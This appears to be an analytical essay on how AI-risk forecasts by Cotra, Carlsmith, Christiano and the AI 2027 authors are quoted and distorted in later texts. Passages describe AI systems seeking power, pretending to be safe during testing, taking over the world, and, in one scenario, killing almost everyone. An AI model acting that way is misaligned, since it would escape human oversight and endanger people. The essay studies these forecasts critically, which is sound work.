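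Another long reply was evidently by Karnofsky, since its author said he had overseen the AI work from 2016 to 2022. He quoted the probabilities he had published in 2021, which were at least 10% for transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He had also said he could sympathize with anyone whose probability for 2060 was between 25% and 75%. His median of 2060 was about ten years later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI later. Karnofsky conceded that his timelines might count as bad, since he now put more than 50% on transformative AI by about 2031.

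Karnofsky didn't accept that a poor forecast implied poor decisions. A 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed to him "plenty to motivate urgent action", and he said he had spent a good deal of time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. Cotra's account in the 2021 interview supports him. She told Filan that the main question for Open Philanthropy was whether transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years. The organization had already been betting that it was, and the report supplied a case for that bet. She expected that Open Philanthropy would have moved toward slower projects, such as working with high school students, if she had found no plausible route within 30 years. On this account, the probability of an early arrival mattered more to the grants than the median, which is the number most people quote.

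Yudkowsky had rejected this defense in advance. He compared it to a ship that has hit an iceberg, where a well-dressed passenger concedes a 10% chance of sinking within the next week while someone else tries to get people into the lifeboats. The comparison works if people already had good reason to think the danger was far greater. It does less to support the factual claim he had asked insiders to contradict, that Open Philanthropy planned its grants around a 30-year median.

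Yudkowsky had also changed the definition of what was being forecast. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has written his own AI forecasts, pointed out that Cotra had predicted a tenfold acceleration of growth, not AGI. He still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for that event and gave 2045 as his own median. Another commenter guessed that Cotra's forecast would have implied about 2056 for an AI able to kill all humans and then run the economy by itself. Cotra's 2020 estimate could therefore turn out too late for AGI and about right for growth. Commenters in the thread also argued about whether the title of *AI 2027* overstated its authors' confidence.

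An institution can honestly disclaim a report that it uses. "This is not our institutional view" may mean only that nobody has officially approved the conclusions, and nothing in the thread contradicts Cotra on that. The report may still be good evidence of what the institution thinks, particularly when its head calls the forecast the most informative one he knows. Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, went further in *lukeprog's quick takes*, saying that he gave a personal view because "no single institutional view exists". That may well be accurate, but if there is no institutional view, saying that a report doesn't represent it gives readers little information.

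Sponsoring a report also doesn't mean endorsing it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the 2025 discussion, saw the reports as earnest attempts to work out the truth in public, which a funder might reasonably support without agreeing with every result. Yudkowsky replied that earnest people can still be responsible for their errors. That is true, but the organization is responsible for how it used the forecast, and a disclaimer can't remove that responsibility. Open Philanthropy could have made the argument much easier to settle by stating next to the disclaimer what it did rely on, for instance that it planned its grants around at least a 10% chance by 2036.

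### Cotra's later estimates

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Part of the reason was that she now set a lower bar for transformative AI. She thought systems that automate most of machine-learning research would be enough, because they would speed up the rest. In a LessWrong discussion with Kokotajlo and the forecaster Ege Erdil in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do fully remotely.

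Listing 2050, 2040 and 2036 as successive forecasts of one event overstates how much Cotra's expectations about AI progress changed, since some of the movement comes from changes in how she defined the event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives both the 2050 and 2040 figures but stops at the 2022 estimate, although it appeared in 2026. It attributes the ten-year change to faster algorithmic progress and scaling, and doesn't mention that Cotra had also lowered the bar for what counted as the event.

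Yudkowsky was right to use the older figure in 2025, because he was asking what Open Philanthropy had believed in 2020. Full-text copies of Cotra's note, however, include its 2020 warning that estimates will change but not the fact that hers did. One mirror of LessWrong partly solves this by listing later posts that link to the original. The list includes Cotra's update and an EA Forum post from the following day, "Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040", whose title gives the old and new medians.

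## Joe Carlsmith's 5% estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

In April 2021, seven months after Cotra released her draft, her colleague Joe Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which examines whether advanced AI systems might permanently take power from humans. He called the contents his "personal (rough, unstable) views", not Open Philanthropy's. He broke his forecast into six claims and gave a credence for each, so later authors could repeat the overall estimate, the individual credences, or both.

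### The six premises

The full report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Carlsmith called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Power-seeking here means gaining or keeping power in ways nobody intended, because of problems with a system's objectives. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures.

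| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the premises above it | Chance that it and all those above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power once deployed is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
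| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5%. He was least sure about the difficulty of building safe systems. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually encounters. He also thought that ordinary testing would expose many problems, unless systems successfully pretended to be safe. He gave the trillion-dollar premise 65% because he expected smaller accidents to come first, and people might respond to those in time.

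Every credence after the first is conditional. The 40% for humanity permanently losing power assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and that the other earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's unconditional credence in that outcome was 5.4%. A writer who reported that "Carlsmith gives 40% to AI disempowering humanity" would copy the number correctly but overstate his credence more than sevenfold.

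### How firmly he held the figure

Carlsmith called the 5% "highly-unstable" in the report's introduction, and in the section with the calculation he wrote that the numbers "should be held very lightly", partly because he hadn't worded the premises precisely enough for a proper forecast. He reported in a footnote that low and high inputs gave results from about 0.1% to 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. At least one copy of the report gives the low end of the wider range as 1%, but it has probably lost a decimal point, because Carlsmith gave the figure as 0.1% in three comments on the post.

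He also considered any estimate built from these premises a lower bound, because AI systems could cause the catastrophe without all six being true. For instance, someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would "probably bump this up a bit" by a percentage point or two to account for such cases, but called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". He also had two reasons to doubt that his estimate was high enough to need raising. He suspected that detailed visions of the future like his usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

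Carlsmith wrote that his main point was the "disturbingly substantive risk" of humanity losing control within his or his children's lifetimes, rather than the specific numbers. He gave numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" would be harder to disagree with productively.

### Bensinger's objections

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organization, raised the best-known objections in the comments on Carlsmith's post. He noted that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means about 95% confidence that none will happen, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". Adding the extra point or two to the estimate only lowered that confidence to about 94%. He thought the world already looked like one in which the catastrophe happens by default, and asked what evidence could have raised Carlsmith's estimate.

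Carlsmith replied that 5% might well be too low, but at times it seemed too high to him. He didn't think sounding overconfident was a strong objection by itself, because some claims deserve a low probability. If Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, one should doubt the next one, even if it turns out to be right. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, added that 5% is a less bold estimate than 95% when the event is very specific, since most events that specific never happen.

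Restating Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 as a 95% chance of no catastrophe doesn't change the estimate, but it makes a cautious-looking number look bold. The restatement is accurate only if it includes the date. More than a third of the 95% comes from his 35% credence that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070, and such systems might still be built later and cause a catastrophe. He noted that later dates would raise his numbers.

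Bensinger suspected that the method itself had pushed the estimate down, a problem Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, and each extra step lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 80% can't give more than 26% to a conclusion that needs six steps, however strong the evidence. People may also judge later steps without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened, though that assumption would often make the later ones more likely.

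Carlsmith had discussed these biases in the report and tried to check for them by redoing the estimate with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original 5%. He doubted that this proved much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. In the comments he argued that refusing to split a claim into steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also said that the scenarios he had left out made up at most about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%, so the adjustment of a point or two looks small by his own reasoning.

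Other commenters were divided. Gregory Lewis, who had experience in forecasting, wrote that good forecasters often break questions down this way, and that doing so usually corrects a tendency to overestimate dramatic events. The longest chain he remembered using had four steps. Christiano thought that the argument did depend on several separate things happening, but that the method would give too low an estimate if one underlying cause made several of them likely to happen together.

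In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Carlsmith published assessments that Open Philanthropy had requested, with each reviewer's credences for the premises and an overall probability. Daniel Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to about 44%, but his overall probability was 65%. He listed the multi-stage problem among his objections, so it may explain part of the gap. The reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Nate Soares's figure of more than 77%.

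Ben Pace, another critic of the six-step method, had assumed that Carlsmith trusted the result. After Carlsmith pointed to the range of 0.1% to 40%, Pace conceded that he had been "overestimating how robust" Carlsmith thought the numbers were. The report included these qualifications, but Pace, who wrote several long comments, had still formed the wrong impression. Exact figures probably encourage this mistake, even when the author says they are rough.

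### Lower bounds read as estimates

Bensinger's wider complaint was that effective altruists tended to publish low numbers about AI. For example, Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that there was "at least 10%" chance of transformative AI within 20 years. A lower bound is easier to defend than a best guess and may be enough to justify working on the problem. But Bensinger argued that readers then don't learn the author's actual estimate, and remember the lower bound as if it were the estimate. He also cited 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe from AI within a century at between 1% and 10%. He believed at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would have given a figure above 10% for a closely related claim.

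As his third example, Bensinger said that the wording of Christiano's original draft of *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay on how AI could go wrong, led journalists to think a sudden or violent AI takeover was fairly unlikely.

Carlsmith agreed that the higher estimates deserve attention when deciding how cautious to be, and said he might emphasize them more in the report. But he wanted to keep that question separate from what he believed, since an author can also exaggerate a risk for the sake of caution. He also disputed Bensinger's claim about researchers' views. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, offered to bet against the claim, and a survey followed. According to the commenter Ryan Carey, it found that safety researchers' estimates were around 30%, somewhat lower than Bensinger had expected.

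Carey contrasted this with a group of estimates "at about 3%", which included Carlsmith's, 80,000 Hours' and Karnofsky's from 2016. None of the three had given 3%, and the Karnofsky sentence that Bensinger had quoted was about when transformative AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Within five weeks, in the same comment thread, Carey had reduced a six-part estimate, a range and a lower bound to a single number.

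### The 2022 update

In May 2022 Carlsmith added to the report's abstract that his estimate "has gone up, and is now at >10%". He repeated the update in the introduction and at the start of the section on probabilities, but he did not change the calculation, so someone who goes straight to it will find only 5%. The abstract is hard to quote without the update because it gives the two figures side by side.

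The notes don't show which of the six credences had changed. Greater confidence that APS systems would arrive in time can't explain the whole increase, because raising that credence from 65% to 100% would bring the product only to 7.9%, or just under 10% with two extra points for other scenarios. Carlsmith must also have become more worried about a later premise or about scenarios outside the argument. The new figure, ">10%", is also a lower bound, the kind of number Bensinger had criticized, and could mean 11% or 50%.

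### What eight later texts kept

The following eight texts aren't a representative sample, so they show what can happen to the estimate but not how often.

Shah's summary of the report in the Alignment Newsletter (2021) and Soares's review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, appeared before Carlsmith updated his estimate. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, *AI Probability Trees* and rileyharris's post *Summary* (2023) also summarize Carlsmith's argument, though the last covers a shorter version of the report.

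The other three, which use the report as a source for their own work, are Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023); AI Impacts' announcement of that review, *New report*; and Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the only one of the eight from 2025 or later.

| Text | Figure | Names 2070? | Premises | Update to above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
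| Alignment Newsletter | 5%, plus a couple of points | Yes | Condensed | Not yet made |
| Soares's *Comments* | "At least" 5% | Yes | Soares substitutes three of his own | Not yet made |
| *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* | About 5% | Yes | Mentions the steps and the multiplication | Yes |
| *AI Probability Trees* | About 5% | Yes | All six, with credences | Only that Carlsmith no longer fully endorses the numbers |
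| rileyharris | Above 10% | Yes | Grouped into three events | Gives only the new figure |
| Hadshar's review | None beside the premises | Yes, in a table | All six, without credences | No |
| AI Impacts | None | No | No | No |
| Thorstad | None beside the premises | Yes | All six, without credences | No |

The summaries kept the most, as expected of texts meant to report Carlsmith's view. Both texts that give the updated figure kept the "greater than", so neither made the mistake Bensinger warned about. Soares did the opposite and added a lower bound, writing that Carlsmith had concluded there was "at least a 5% chance" of catastrophe. This is partly justified, because Carlsmith did call estimates from his premises lower bounds. But his central estimate sometimes fell to 1%, so he hadn't committed to at least 5%. Soares himself thought 5% was much too low.

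*AI Probability Trees* reproduces the premises and much of Carlsmith's reasoning. But it doesn't mention that his estimate had risen, so a reader who learns that he "no longer fully endorses" the numbers can't tell whether he had become more or less worried. It also quotes the sentence with the final multiplication as ending "by 2070.181". The 181 is a footnote number. The post omits the footnote itself, in which Carlsmith gave the range from 0.1% to 40% and advised against putting much weight on the result.

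AI Impacts' announcement leaves out Carlsmith's estimate, but the omission did little harm because the announcement cites him for a definition of power-seeking and as further reading. Hadshar replaced "by 2070" with "in the not-too-distant future" in her version of the first premise, but she printed the two versions side by side in an appendix.

Thorstad's version is more misleading. He introduces the six premises with "Carlsmith holds that by 2070" and lists them as flat statements, ending with the disempowerment of humanity and an existential catastrophe. A literal reader would conclude that Carlsmith predicts a catastrophe, when he gave it a probability of 5%, and later more than 10%. Carlsmith's own abstract also lists the claims flatly, but it introduces them with "On this argument" and gives his estimate right after them.

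Thorstad explains in a footnote that he removed the conditions from the premises. His criticism doesn't depend on Carlsmith's credences, since he attacks the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. As one of the reviewers in 2021, he had also given his own credences for the same six premises. The omission is reasonable for his purpose, but "Carlsmith argues" or "Carlsmith considers" would have avoided the problem.

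### Why six credences become one number

A writer with one sentence to spare will cite the 5% figure rather than the six credences behind it, because most readers want to know how likely a catastrophe is. The credences give that probability only when multiplied together, and each one must be quoted with its premise and conditions. The report's premise about safe systems, for example, is 45 words long and uses two technical terms that Carlsmith defines elsewhere.

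The 5% product is also easier to compare with other people's estimates than the separate probabilities multiplied to get it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for instance, uses single figures from a public list of estimates. The paper's own model has several stages, but the economists who wrote it knew of no expert estimates for those stages. Some summaries omit even the single figure. For example, a machine-written abstract of Carlsmith's draft report in Stafforini's bibliography describes the probability only as "currently low".

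A citation that gives only the 5% omits Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that a catastrophe probably won't happen by 2070. *AI Probability Trees* shows how his credences divide the remaining 95%. In 35% of cases, APS systems aren't possible by then, and in 13% they are possible but people have no strong incentive to build them. In 31%, safe systems aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones. The remaining cases are mostly accidents that cause less than a trillion dollars in damage or that people contain. Someone who thinks APS systems will certainly be possible by 2070 can use this breakdown to adjust Carlsmith's estimate to 7.9%, as he invited readers to do, but couldn't work that out from the 5% alone.

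Reviewers can also reach the same overall estimate while disagreeing sharply about the premises. In Carlsmith's table of reviews, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave an overall probability of about 2%. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070 and a 95% chance of trillion-dollar damage if the earlier premises were true. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same premises. If APS systems became possible tomorrow and neither reviewer changed any other credence, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%.

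## Paul Christiano's 2023 probabilities of AI takeover

Paul Christiano, who took part in the argument over Carlsmith's 5%, gave two probabilities of his own in Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), an interview released on April 24 by a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency. He had led OpenAI's language model alignment team and by then ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. On April 27 he published "My views on 'doom'" on LessWrong, where he replaced the two numbers with eight, each answering a separate question. He said in the comments that he wrote the post largely because some people had misinterpreted the podcast figures.

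### What he said on the podcast

Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance* (2023) has the fullest quotations. Asked how likely a full Yudkowsky-style doom scenario was, Christiano said there was something like a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He also said he expected a slower transition than Yudkowsky does, lasting perhaps a year, and that many things might then "feel like AI problems" because they would happen so soon after people built AI. Overall, he said, this brought him closer to a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. The 50% figure seems to cover any disaster in that period, not only a takeover that kills people.

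Before the episode was out, Bankless writer Hoffman described the 10–20% in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* as the chance of misalignment leading to a "catastrophic outcome for the human race". This leaves out the takeover and the deaths, which were part of the definition.

News sites covered the interview in early May, and their headlines gave different probabilities. Business Insider put 50% in its headline and gave both figures, 50% and 10–20%, in the article. Cuthbertson (2023), *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, in the Independent, gave only the 50/50 figure and introduced it as a significant chance that AI would destroy humanity. The article quoted the remark about things feeling like AI problems, but readers couldn't see why it mattered without the lower figure. Bove (2023), *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's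 a '10 to 20% chance'*, in Fortune, used the lower figure in the headline and gave both in the text. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used only the top of that range in its headline. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put 50% in the headline and included both quotations in the text.

The articles by Business Insider, Cuthbertson and Bove are all dated May 3, six days after Christiano published his clarification, and none of them mentions it.

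### The eight estimates and how they overlap

Christiano defined an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share their values or care much about helping them. He thought humans might survive it and the result might not even be objectively terrible, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average. He put the probability of takeover at 22%, with 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build later.

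He put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of "powerful AI", meaning AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. AI takeover accounted for 11 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, for 9. He put 46% on humanity irreversibly damaging its future within the same ten years. This total consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other lasting mistakes during rapid technological change, such as creating a permanent dystopia or "driving ourselves crazy".

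The 22%, 20% and 46% therefore overlap, so adding them would count some futures two or three times. Subtracting the overlaps gives probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Part of the 22% (takeover)? | Part of the 20% (most humans dead)? | Part of the 46% (damaged future)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
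| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

The second row is approximate. A commenter pointed out that the 11% for deaths in a takeover covers only the first ten years, so some people who survive that period might die later. Christiano replied to a similar question that almost all of the takeover risk falls within those ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. He also said that "most" meant more than half of humanity.

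Christiano's P(doom) depends on what the person asking means by doom. It is 11% if doom means that AI systems take over and most people die, 20% if it means that most people die soon after powerful AI is built, from any cause, 22% if it means that humans lose control, and 46% if it means any irreversible damage. He gave all four figures on the same day, and the highest is about four times the lowest. A commenter on Carlsmith's report had warned of this problem, noting that an author can lower an estimate of "risk from misaligned AI" by defining the category narrowly and counting the other dangers elsewhere.

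Even the widest category has unclear limits. A reader of *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, an EA Forum post, imagined an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years before things improve. That future isn't good, but the damage isn't irreversible, so the 54% in the last row is not Christiano's probability of a good future.

His estimates also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. He wrote in the comments that with no effort to avoid one, his 15% for systems built by humans would be more like 50%. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely, although he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning. Quoting the 15% to argue that the problem needs no attention would be a misuse, since the figure is that low partly because he expects the problem to get attention.

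### Half a significant figure

Christiano put his warnings after the definitions and before the numbers. He called the numbers best guesses that didn't come from a calibrated model. Only the 15% was closely related to his job, and he wouldn't recommend deferring to it, "but definitely wouldn't recommend deferring to anything else". He gave different numbers on different days, usually without new evidence, and might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He asked readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures".

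Rounded to one significant figure, 22% becomes 20% and 46% becomes 50%. There is no standard rule for rounding to half a figure, but a rough one follows from counting the available numbers. There are 90 two-figure numbers, from 10 to 99, and nine one-figure numbers. Removing a figure divides the choices by ten, so removing half a figure should divide them by the square root of ten, which leaves about three. If these are 1, 2 and 5, a probability from 5% to 50% can only be 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Christiano's 22% and 20% then both round to 20%, and his 11% and 9% both round to 10%.

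His example of changing from day to day suggests a similar margin. The 33%, 50% and 66% he gives are odds of about one to two, one to one, and two to one, so on a given day he might halve or double the odds he would give at 50%. If his other estimates are equally unsteady, the 22% could be anywhere from 12% to 36%, and the 46% anywhere from 30% to 63%.

The difference between 22% and 20% therefore doesn't show that Christiano thought a takeover slightly more likely than mass death. If he had said 30% for takeover a year later, that wouldn't have shown that he had changed his mind. The ordering of some estimates is still reliable. For example, the 46% includes the 22%, so it has to be at least as large. The precise digits also let readers check that 22, 9 and 15 add up to 46.

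Readers who charted the numbers tended to omit Christiano's warnings about precision. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* copies all the estimates and their definitions but leaves out the warnings. A commenter under the original post made a spreadsheet with one row for each percentage point and noted that one block might need to move up or down by a row or two, which is a much smaller error than Christiano had described.

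### Which number the lists chose

Scott Alexander had listed Christiano at 10–20% on March 13, six weeks before the post, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). Alexander introduced the list with a remark about the risk of human extinction, but he didn't define each person's figure. He cautioned that the list wrongly made it look as if everyone except Yudkowsky was at 50% or below, because he had trouble thinking of other pessimists who were famous enough and had published a number. He put his own estimate at about 33%, but said that he went back and forth "more than I can really justify".

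Alexander made his list before Christiano wrote these markers, so he couldn't have kept them, but he did leave out the definition behind another estimate, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2%. According to AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, this was the chance that the current race to build generative AI, which Aaronson dated to about 2016, would play a central causal role in human extinction.

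| List | Figure for Christiano | Definition | Warning about precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, March 2023 | 10–20% | Human extinction, from the introduction | None for his figure |
| Wikipedia's P(doom) table | 50% | In a footnote | Only "c." in the footnote |
| PauseAI, earlier copy | Probably 10–20% | General, with a note on the 50% | No |
| PauseAI, later copy | Probably about 50% | General only | No |
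| If Anyone Builds It | 20% and 46% | In his own words | No |
| AI Impacts, December 2023 | 10%, from 2019 | Yes | Yes |

Wikipedia's table gives Christiano 50% and cites Cuthbertson's article, which has neither the lower figure nor a definition. A footnote supplies most of what is missing. It says the 50% is for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future, gives about 20% each for takeover and extinction, notes that they partly overlap, and links to his post. Rounding 46% to "c. 50%" fits a precision of half a significant figure better than 46% does. However, the footnote changes "most humans die" to "human extinction" and omits his advice against deferring to him. An editor seems to have added it fairly recently, since its access date for the post is October 2026.

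The column of percentages can badly mislead on its own. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Wikipedia lists this as ">10%" in the same column as Christiano's 50%, so Christiano looks several times more worried. But Hubinger's figure is for extinction alone, while more than half of Christiano's 46% is for futures in which most people survive. Readers have to open the footnotes to learn what each number covers.

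PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, seems to have switched from one podcast number to the other. An earlier copy of its *List of p(doom) values* places Christiano between Lina Khan and Dario Amodei, whose estimates are around 15%, and adds that cumulative risks "go to 50%" at human-level AI. A later copy places him much higher, next to people at around 50%, and omits the note. Both copies warn that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon, but this warning doesn't make clear what Christiano's own number refers to. The later list also includes a gunshot wound to the chest and one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which encourages readers to treat every figure as a chance of death.

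*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the only list that quotes the 20% and the 46% with Christiano's own definitions. It omits the 22%, the warnings, and the split of the 20% into 11% and 9%. The split matters for a book about AI killing everyone, because nearly half of Christiano's 20% probability of mass death comes from scenarios without a takeover.

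AI Impacts did best on definitions and markers. Its table has a column for what each person is estimating, and the introduction names Christiano among those who said that their figures were rough or changed from day to day. But in December 2023, seven months after the post, AI Impacts still gave a 2019 estimate as Christiano's most recent, although it listed Carlsmith's later figure as well as his 5%. The 2019 estimate was that failing to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation, which isn't the probability of any event. Either a 10% chance of losing all of the future's value or a 20% chance of losing half of it would give that result.

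*Existential risk from AI survey results*, an EA Forum post, compares estimates in a plain list with short clarifications in brackets. One clarifies that an earlier figure of Christiano's concerned only one type of alignment failure. By contrast, the AI-written Longterm Wiki biography reduces his views to a P(doom) of about 10–20%, although Longterm Wiki's description of the post keeps the warning that its estimates are rough.

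### Dividing one estimate by another

In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on the podcast Doom Debates that his P(doom) was about 12% and that he gave at least 9% to human extinction by 2050. Together these figures imply that if doom happens, there is at least a 75% chance (9/12) that it includes extinction by 2050. A commenter under Christiano's post thought this was much too high. The commenter divided Christiano's 20% for most humans dying by his 46% for a damaged future, and concluded that Christiano's equivalent figure was below 43%. Since "most humans" isn't everyone, the commenter guessed that the true figure was probably below 30%.

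The commenter was careful about some of the differences between the two questions, noting that powerful AI might arrive too late to cause extinction by 2050. But if powerful AI arrives in 2030, an extinction in 2045 counts toward Buterin's figure and falls outside Christiano's ten years, so 43% isn't a strict upper limit. The effect is probably small, because Christiano expects most of the takeover risk to come early.

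A larger problem is that dividing two rough numbers can produce a very rough one. The 46% consists of the 20% in which most people die and the 26% in which they don't. If the 20% should be doubled and the 26% halved, the result is 40 divided by 53, or 75%, the figure the commenter was trying to refute. If the 20% should be halved and the 26% doubled, the result is 10 divided by 62, or 16%. Both cases are extreme, but with a margin that wide, "below 43%" is far less certain than it sounds.

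The commenter's general point is still probably right. Christiano wrote in the comments that he thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures. That sentence, which contains no numbers, supports that point better than the division does.

### Whether the numbers tell anyone anything

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied to the post with quick estimates of his own. He thought it slightly easier to solve alignment than to take over the world, and gave 60% to alignment coming first and 40% to takeover. He put 10% on a catastrophe from misuse of AI, for example to make weapons. He also set aside 33% for "Knightian uncertainty", which usually means uncertainty that can't sensibly be expressed as a probability, but which he used for the chance that the future wouldn't fit his categories. His figure for takeover was 24%, which equals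 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4, and his figure for doom was 31%.

Ngo noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's. He guessed that this mostly reflected "the uninformativeness of explicit credences in this domain" and said he rarely found such credences useful. On this view, two people who don't know the answer both end up around a quarter, and their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

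Christiano largely accepted this. He put his views into words, saying that an AI takeover could really happen and wasn't an exotic scenario, and that the world would probably be changing very fast by the time people built powerful AI. He didn't think his credences added much "except as a way of quantifying that basic stance", and Ngo agreed.

The case for stating numbers is stronger than that exchange suggests, partly because the numbers showed where Ngo and Christiano disagree. Their takeover estimates nearly match, but Christiano gave 24% to disasters without a takeover and Ngo only about 7%, which Ngo named as the main difference between them. If both had written only that "AI takeover is a real possibility", they would have seemed to agree fully.

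Another commenter, who put the chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. Christiano had written publicly about AI risk for years, yet this reader misjudged his position until he stated a number and what it measured. A third commenter put the chance of disaster above 95% if governance of AI is mostly ineffective. Christiano compared this with his own 50% for takeover without any policy effort. He said that the meaning of "no intervention" was seriously ambiguous, but he still thought the gap pointed to a real disagreement. The commenter then explained that the 95% rested on a different condition, that whatever measures people try turn out to be insufficient.

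If Anyone Builds It raises a different objection in a footnote to its own list, criticizing people for giving a single probability instead of one for each response society might choose. A person may have a high P(doom) because they think nobody can prevent catastrophe, or because they think people could prevent it but won't. If readers assume the first when most experts mean the second, they may give up on a problem that people could solve. Christiano gives separate probabilities of this kind, 15% with efforts at prevention and 50% without them. However, the 50% is in a comment, and none of the lists includes it.

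A commenter in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* hoped some organization would run a survey to collect easily comparable estimates. Shah had given an optimistic 90% in an interview, and he warned that he might have said something else at another time of day. He also pointed out that the figure covered only AI systems working against humans, a limit stated near the beginning of the interview transcript.

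Alexander later adopted much the same remedy as Christiano. After what he called a "minor spat" over someone misinterpreting his beliefs, he collected them in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* so that he could refer people to one page. He first defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, then gave a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

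## AI 2027 and the press reports of its forecast

Alexander also helped to write *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, which appeared on its own website in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI. He worked on the scenario with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, with part-time help from Romeo Dean. Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

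In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to automate more and more of its own research. During 2027 this sets off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. By about the end of the year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AI 2027 has two endings. In the one its writers found more plausible, companies and governments keep racing, and AI systems kill almost everyone in mid-2030. In the other, the company slows down a little and humans stay in control. Over a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

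### Where the authors stated their confidence

The introduction to *AI 2027* calls its scenario the authors' "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". The most informative marker was in a footnote to the "best guess" sentence, where the authors wrote that they disagreed somewhat about dates, that their median for AGI was "somewhat longer" than the scenario depicted, and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". Readers who didn't open the footnote could not learn from the introduction that the authors thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027.

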